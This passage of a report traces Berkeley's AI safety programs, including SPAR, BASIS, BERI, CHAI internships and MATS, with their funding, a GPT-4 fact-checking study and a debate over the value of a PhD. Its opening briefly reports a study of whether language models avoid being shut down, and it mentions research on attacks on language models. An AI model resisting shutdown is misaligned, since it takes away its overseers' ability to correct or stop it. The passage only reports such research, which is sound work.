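By summer 2023, at least three projects had published work. Jenner's team compared methods for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. Lermen, van der Weij and Lang tested whether language models would avoid being shut down in text scenarios. Pelrine's team presented its paper at a student workshop at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

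### A SPAR paper on misinformation

In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell true statements from false ones, and whether it could identify the statements it couldn't judge. They collected 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between late September 2021 and November 2022. Most of GPT-4's training data predated these ratings, so it was unlikely to include them.

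Some of the statements make no sense alone, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Three people therefore sorted the whole collection into statements that a reader could evaluate as written ("possible"), statements missing important context ("hard"), and statements that no one could evaluate ("impossible"), which made up almost a quarter of the total.

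The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer 1 for true or 0 for false. It sometimes answered 0.5 anyway, so they added a second prompt that invited it to answer 0.5 when unsure. They compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa-large, an older, much smaller language model they had trained on earlier PolitiFact ratings. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Type of statement | Number | RoBERTa-large | GPT-4, told to answer 0 or 1 | GPT-4, allowed to decline (answered statements only) |
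|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 79% | 91% | 94% |
| Hard | 581 | 64% | 74% | 87% |
| Impossible | 449 | 84% | 71% | 91% |
| All | 1,957 | 76% | 81% | 92% |

RoBERTa-large did best on the statements that nobody could evaluate. Pelrine and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned patterns specific to PolitiFact's material, which would not help it elsewhere. GPT-4 did worse on statements with less context, as a system that uses general knowledge should.

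When given the option, GPT-4 declined to answer for 906 statements, nearly half the collection, including 306 of the impossible ones (about two thirds) and 352 of the hard ones. This may be a good tradeoff for a fact-checking tool, because a confident wrong answer can mislead someone who would otherwise have looked the matter up.

The percentages overstate how well every system performed, however, because about 85% of the statements carried one of PolitiFact's three "false" ratings. A program that called everything false would have beaten GPT-4's 81%. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure because it gives true and false statements equal weight. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100 and RoBERTa-large scored 64, while always answering "false" would have scored about 46. Allowing GPT-4 to decline raised its score to 77 on the statements it answered.

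Results also depended on the version of GPT-4. With the same prompt on an older PolitiFact collection, the March 2023 version was right 66.5% of the time and the June version 56%.

The work is closer to fact-checking than to controlling advanced AI, but it was a substantial result for a part-time program and included a new public dataset in English and French. None of its eight authors gave Berkeley as an affiliation. They came from universities in Montreal, Pennsylvania, the Netherlands and Italy, and thanked "Berkeley SPAR for helping connect collaborators and start the project".

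### What went wrong

BASIS acknowledged problems with the round. The organizers had started preparing only about a month before the semester, which left little time for publicity. One organizer visited another computer science club and met students who liked the idea but already had other commitments. The organizers had not thought through each step of the application process, and they spent much of their time relaying emails between applicants and mentors. One person did most of this work and did not delegate enough of it.

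The organizers had also decided not to apply for funding, partly because time was short and partly because they had heard that similar student programs had failed to get any. As a result, BASIS could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs. Because the organizers had left the projects alone, they often could not tell which ones were going off track. The Oxford program avoided this problem by having its organizers help assign tasks, which takes more of their time.

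SPAR was meant to relieve a shortage of organizers, but it had run into the same shortage itself, and central administration could help only if someone had time to do it.

### From a campus club to Kairos

In autumn 2023, student groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford joined BASIS in running SPAR. Mentors proposed projects in two waves because Stanford's academic calendar differs from the other two schools'. Sett, who wrote the announcement for the second wave, counted 18 projects in the first, most in alignment research, and asked for more on governance and engineering. The three groups kept the two-wave plan for spring 2024, with projects lasting at least three months. Berkeley students no longer had priority with mentors, since BASIS had promised equal deadlines and a fully shared process. Recruiting widely also suited the program's purpose, since many students had no relevant projects at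 their own institutions, according to SPAR's *For Mentors* page.

The students soon gave up control of SPAR. When SPAR (2024) invited applications for summer 2024, a small team outside the university groups was running it entirely online, and it had opened to non-students. That autumn Kairos (2024), a new organization for people early in their AI safety careers, announced that it would take over SPAR permanently. Kairos also took over a program that paired organizers of university AI safety groups with experienced mentors, so it could offer new student groups some of the help that BASIS had lacked.

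The program then grew quickly. The later figures in this table come from SPAR's calls for applications and from Kairos.

| Round | Run by | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | BASIS | 11 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023, first wave | Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford | 18 | n/a |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 46 | more than 160 |
| Autumn 2025 | Kairos | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | more than 130 | n/a |

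For spring 2026, SPAR listed mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, MIRI and many universities, and added projects on biosecurity. It did not require research experience, and reported that many successful participants had started without any. Mentors could still set their own requirements.

Later that year, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for a single round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. That is roughly one applicant in eleven or twelve, compared with two in five in the first round, though Kairos thought many of the additional applications were weak. It had also raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The money funds SPAR and several other programs, and is almost three times the total of the foundation's three direct grants to CHAI.

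### What participants did next

There seems to be no public count of what the 38 people in the first round went on to do. The best available figure is for all of Kairos's programs combined. Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants who now worked full time on AI safety, then checked each result by hand. It found around 80 at organizations it considered central to the field, and called this a conservative estimate.

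SPAR alone had filled more than 460 places in 2025, so 80 is a modest share of all participants, although many participants were still studying or had only just finished. It is harder to say how many of the 80 owed their careers to the programs. Kairos believes a large fraction did, based on surveys before and after its programs and on the number of people who had no other contact with the field. But mentors pick the applicants who look most likely to succeed, and some of those would have entered AI safety anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, but Kairos did not report doing so.

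One reader of Kairos's announcement doubted that more safety researchers would make AI safer, since their work might let AI companies move faster. Another commenter, who runs a university group, replied that safety work is so neglected that a program would probably be worthwhile even if it trained one researcher in AI capabilities for each safety researcher. The first reader answered with an example in which AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people making their systems more capable. High salaries attract plenty of candidates for the nine jobs, but the safety researcher may be hard to find, in which case training equal numbers of each could speed the companies up. The disagreement depends on whether a lack of safety staff holds companies back, and neither commenter gave evidence about that. The worry applies less to people who go into policy, whom Kairos also trains.

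### BASIS after SPAR

BASIS kept a smaller research program on campus after SPAR left. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) listed five projects, which generally required at least 8 to 10 hours a week. Organizers screened the applications and usually sent each student's to no more than two mentors, who made the final choice. This spared mentors some of the sorting they had done in 2023.

Good Ventures lists an undated Open Philanthropy grant of $227,000 to the university for BASIS's work on education, research and policy. The grant was a little over 1% of what the foundation gave CHAI directly, but it was a large sum for a student club that had started SPAR with no budget.

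The group gave more attention to policy over time. BASIS drafted a syllabus for a policy fellowship, adapted from one by Harvard's AI safety student group, with readings from as late as 2025. The opening weeks cover the difference between AI safety and AI security, how neural networks work, what computing power and data mean for national security, and how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In January 2026 BASIS opened a national policy hackathon in which entrants wrote policy briefs on deepfakes in elections, the effects of data centers on nearby communities, or export controls. The first round was online, and the finalists met in Berkeley at the end of February.

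Students could also encounter AI safety well outside computer science. Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students organized by the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wes Holliday, lists members from around 40 departments, schools and centers, including law, music and classics. The group does not give a founding date, but it was active by spring 2026, when its reading group, *AI Interpretability* (2026), offered graduate students course credit for studying how far researchers can understand how AI systems work internally.

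Its questions are broader than those of most SPAR projects. They include whether people will gradually lose influence as AI systems take over their roles, who will hold power if human labor loses its value, and whether humanity could decide not to build some kinds of AI, as it has with human cloning. Its speakers have included open opponents of current AI development. In a talk the university published as Berkeley Talks' *An evolutionary biologist makes the case for pausing AI*, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US compared AI developers' confidence to that of factories that had workers shape radium-coated brushes with their lips. The autumn 2026 series opened on September 8 with Berkeley AI Risk's *Nate Soares talk + pizza* (2026), a public lecture by MIRI's president.

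## Interns, money and people between the campus and independent groups

Eight of the twelve researchers who supervised SPAR's first projects came from independent groups. CHAI also had ties to those groups through training programs, an annual workshop and the jobs its graduates took. The charity BERI gave practical support to CHAI and some of the groups.

### Why CHAI used an outside charity

CHAI had little time to arrange its first annual workshop in 2017, and university staff could not help outside working hours. BERI, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had just founded, hired an event coordinator for it. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, who was about to start her PhD and had been running CHAI's website, wrote that the developer usually finished a request the same day, which left her more time for research. BERI (2017) gave both examples in a funding proposal.

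The main argument for BERI was speed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), which records a small early grant, explains that BERI stayed independent of any university so that it could help several organizations and act faster than a university could. BERI could try out several contractors, typically for two months, before hiring one for longer. It could also pay for work that academics had little reason to do themselves, such as turning research code into software others could use. Such work can help an engineer find a job but does little for a PhD student whose career depends on papers.

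BERI asked for $162,490 for eighteen months of its own operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy granted the full $403,890 (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017). It then gave another $250,000 for machine learning engineers, because its staff had concluded from conversations with professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help.

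The largest of these grants came in February 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator. Open Philanthropy later added $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. At the rates CHAI advertised in 2023, $250,000 a year would pay about 12 to 16 in-person interns, with nothing left for software or computing.

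These four grants total almost $2.3 million, about an eighth of what the foundation gave CHAI directly. BERI relied less on Open Philanthropy than CHAI did. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page. BERI later said it had provided over $6 million in support since 2017 to researchers at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and other universities. It commonly paid for equipment, software, food, Uber rides and expert help, which it said researchers would find difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels.

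BERI also handled money for the MATS training program. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* lists three grants to BERI, totaling $1,008,127, for the program's second cohort. The same charity and foundation therefore helped pay for both CHAI's interns and the trainees of a program outside the university.

### CHAI's interns and the MATS program

CHAI's internship gave people outside Berkeley's PhD programs a few months of research at the center. Undergraduates, graduate students and working engineers could apply if they had a background in mathematics and computer science. Each intern worked on a project with a CHAI PhD student or postdoc as mentor. Most arrived without a specific project in mind, and CHAI matched them with a mentor who had one.

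In the round that opened in autumn 2023, CHAI reviewed the written applications, gave an online programming test to the people who passed that review, and let mentors interview anyone they were interested in. Offers went out the following February, and applicants with more than one offer could choose between mentors.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) recruited for its winter program at the same time. The dates below come partly from its 2023 call for applications, *ML/AI Safety Research Program*.

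| | CHAI internship | MATS, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | November 13, 2023 | November 17, 2023 (November 10 for one mentor) |
| Start | Usually April or May 2024 | January 8, 2024 |
| Length | 12 to 16 weeks | 10 weeks, with a possible extension |
| Pay per month | $5,000 in person, $3,500 remote | $4,800 |
| Mentors | CHAI's PhD students and postdocs | Researchers from many organizations |

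MATS scholars started about seven weeks after the main deadline, while CHAI's interns usually waited five months or more. University procedures may explain some of the difference, but they still allowed for a quick process. CHAI (2024) advertised a policy internship on April 2 with a deadline of April 17, and planned to finish interviewing by early May. The internship was in person, paid $5,000 a month and was for enrolled students. Interns would work on turning policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy, and CHAI expected each of them to publish a paper as first author.

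MATS was also much larger. In its review of the winter program, MATS reported 63 scholars and 20 mentors, though its list has 23 mentors. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The organizers cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after former scholars said they would have come for less, and the savings paid for about 18 more places. Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, ran two programs that winter and adopted the same $30 rate.

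The program was large enough that the organizers' choice of mentors could affect the whole field, which they estimated at about 500 technical researchers. They tried to support a range of approaches, and asked whether a mentor already had enough students through a university. Even so, 52% of the scholars' final presentations involved interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, and the organizers planned to reduce its share. Almost all the mentors said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own research.

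Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. The mentors had chosen and trained these scholars, so their predictions are probably generous. Some MATS alumni went on to prominent work. MATS's *Winter 2023* page names Marius Hobbhahn, who was in the previous winter's cohort and founded the evaluation group Apollo Research.

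The two programs shared people and subjects. Erik Jenner of CHAI, who had supervised one of SPAR's first projects, was a MATS mentor that winter. Someone who shared the notice for CHAI's own internship listed reward learning, attacks on language models and interpretability as examples of its researchers' interests, and warned that this might not be obvious from the center's website. Three of the ten entries on a later list of possible CHAI mentors describe work close to Russell's program, on assistants that are uncertain what their user wants, reasoning with probabilities, and learning preferences from behavior. The other seven range from interpretability to missing data in health care. An intern was therefore more likely to get a general introduction to research than training in assistance games.

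*CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* lists the same internship length and pay as in 2023, and adds that most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper.

### The workshop at Asilomar

CHAI's annual workshop brought its researchers together with others in the field. It took place in June at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast about three hours from Berkeley by bus. Nearly 145 people attended in 2022, according to CHAI. For 2023, CHAI (2023) reported "nearly 200" two days after the event, while Russell's progress report gives "over 200". The lower figure fits better with CHAI's later statement that the 2024 workshop had its highest attendance so far, at over 200.

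The 2023 program covered eight subjects, including language models, cooperation between AI systems, governance and human cognition. Russell's preferred method, "well-founded AI", was only one of the eight. Everyone heard a tutorial on each subject before splitting into at most two parallel sessions, so specialists learned the basics of the other areas. Smaller meetings covered AI safety in China and the relationship between AI ethics and AI safety.

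Attendees could also talk privately. CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023), a page of practical information, lists a tool for scheduling one-to-one meetings and a room that any group could book. People could use what they learned but needed permission to say who had told them. This rule makes it easier to discuss unfinished work or disagree with an employer, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to trace which collaborations or ideas began at the workshop.

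CHAI planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth workshop, in June 2026. It also guaranteed a place to the presenter of each accepted poster, which gave less established researchers a way to attend (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The suggested topics ranged from assistance games and formal verification to safeguards for language models.

FAR AI, the nonprofit that had worked on the Go study, also hosted a meeting like CHAI's, in New Orleans in December 2023. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) describes talks by people from companies, universities and nonprofits on subjects that overlapped heavily with CHAI's, such as interpretability, robustness and governance.

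### Where CHAI's people went

Adam Gleave, co-founder and chief executive of the independent group FAR AI, was one of four students who finished PhDs at CHAI in the year to April 2023. Russell lists the others as Michael Dennis, who went to DeepMind; Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon; and Paria Rashidinejad, who took a postdoc at Berkeley. Four people are too few to show a trend, but CHAI was not training people only for academic jobs.

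Gleave did his PhD under Russell on an Open Philanthropy fellowship and had earlier spent time at DeepMind, according to his Foresight Institute profile, *Adam Gleave*. Pour explains in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave* that FAR AI was meant for research that needed more resources than a university could provide but was not ready for a company to turn into a product. Gleave continued to work with CHAI after leaving Berkeley, and he and Dennis co-wrote the Go study with Russell.

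Dan Hendrycks, who was not in Russell's group, took a similar path. He was the lead author of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a paper presenting an exam for language models, which CHAI counted among its papers. After his PhD at Berkeley, he became director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

The most senior move was only partial. In February 2024, Google DeepMind chose Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, to lead its new AI Safety and Alignment organization, according to TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024). Dragan had co-written the papers that introduced assistance games and the off-switch game. She told TechCrunch that she wanted AI models to understand human preferences better and "to know what they don't know". Both aims are close to the principles of assistance games, but her new job covered Google's Gemini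 models, large neural networks of the kind Russell had hoped the field would move beyond.

Dragan split her time between the company and the university. A year after the announcement, she still led a laboratory at Berkeley that studies how AI can work with people. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) lists a $775,000 gift to the laboratory and mentions further support through BERI.

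### A PhD or a job?

People who wanted to work on AI safety had to decide how much time to spend at a university. A PhD taught students to write for the mainstream conferences that Russell wanted to reach. Gleave had a similar aim as a student. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded in 2019, he said that a few more people could make a large difference, especially if they got other AI researchers to pay attention. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the field most lacked people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience.

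By 2024, doing a PhD was no longer the usual advice for people entering AI safety. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argued that newcomers undervalued the degree and recalled that people in the field had often been surprised to hear he was doing one.

Gleave's argument applied to "research leads", people who come up with their own ideas, decide which to test and respond to the results. He thought this skill took about five years to learn and that mentors sped it up. Someone working alone might spend six months on an idea before finding out it was bad. An experienced supervisor can often tell much sooner, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets weekly practice at judging ideas. In a company or an established nonprofit, a junior researcher usually carries out somebody else's plan. Gleave recommended that route for people who wanted to become excellent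 engineers, and said most jobs in AI safety did not need a PhD.

He also admitted that students in an ordinary PhD learn to predict whether a project will work, but learn little about judging whether its result would matter for safety, unless others in their department care about the subject. People at CHAI did, so his own experience is a poor guide to what most PhD students could expect.

One reader objected that many PhD programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who do this. But he said that even a mediocre program teaches habits such as comparing a new method with a baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the results vary. He often found these habits missing in AI safety research by people without PhD training. He had seen many students of imperfect supervisors become good researchers,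 but he conceded that PhD programs might simply admit people who would have done well anyway.

Other readers doubted that universities would train most of the field. One expected AI companies to produce many more alignment researchers, and several pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs. Another worried that academics willing to supervise safety research were leaving for industry. Dragan's appointment three weeks earlier was a partial example, since she kept her Berkeley post but had less time for it.

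The objection about time depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Gleave said a PhD looked unattractive if such AI was likely within five years, but much better if it was ten years away. A reader replied that "within ten years" is not the same as "in ten years", because the former could mean next year. Another answered that a PhD could still be worthwhile if it made later research, say, three times as good.

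Suppose a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful for safety during that time, and triples the value of each year of research afterward. If *T* years remain and *T* is at least 5, the PhD yields 3(*T* − 5) and starting work immediately yields *T*, so the PhD is better only if *T* is more than 7.5. With exactly ten years left, the PhD yields 15, compared with 10 for starting immediately. If five years and ten years are equally likely, both choices have an expected value of 7.5.

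The result changes if the student works on safety throughout. If that work is as valuable as what they would have done elsewhere, the PhD yields *T* for the first five years and 5 + 3(*T* − 5) after that, so it is never the worse choice. The subject of the PhD therefore matters as much as the forecast. This favors a center like CHAI over a department where nobody works on safety. But nobody in the discussion had evidence that a PhD triples the value of later work, and a smaller benefit would weaken the case for doing one.

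Programs like MATS were a middle option. One reader took their popularity as a sign that many researchers were willing to mentor newcomers. Another replied that MATS mentors often met their scholars weekly but only for a few months, while a PhD student has a supervisor for years. MATS's figures partly support both views. Scholars said lack of mentorship had become much less of an obstacle by the end of the winter program, but over 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle. The routes also overlapped, since 28% of the scholars had a PhD or were working toward one.

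A reader of the same post on the EA Forum raised a different problem: research leads had few good places to work once they had learned to set their own direction. Large funders usually wanted work on particular topics, smaller ones were slow and paid for only a year at a time, and academic jobs meant heavy teaching and lower pay. Gleave agreed that funders and employers often had narrow interests, and thought much of the problem was that grantmakers had too little time. He wanted FAR AI to be open-minded, but it still prioritized the ideas that most excited it and suited its style of research. A PhD student with a hands-off supervisor could work on almost anything for three to five years, with funding nearly guaranteed.
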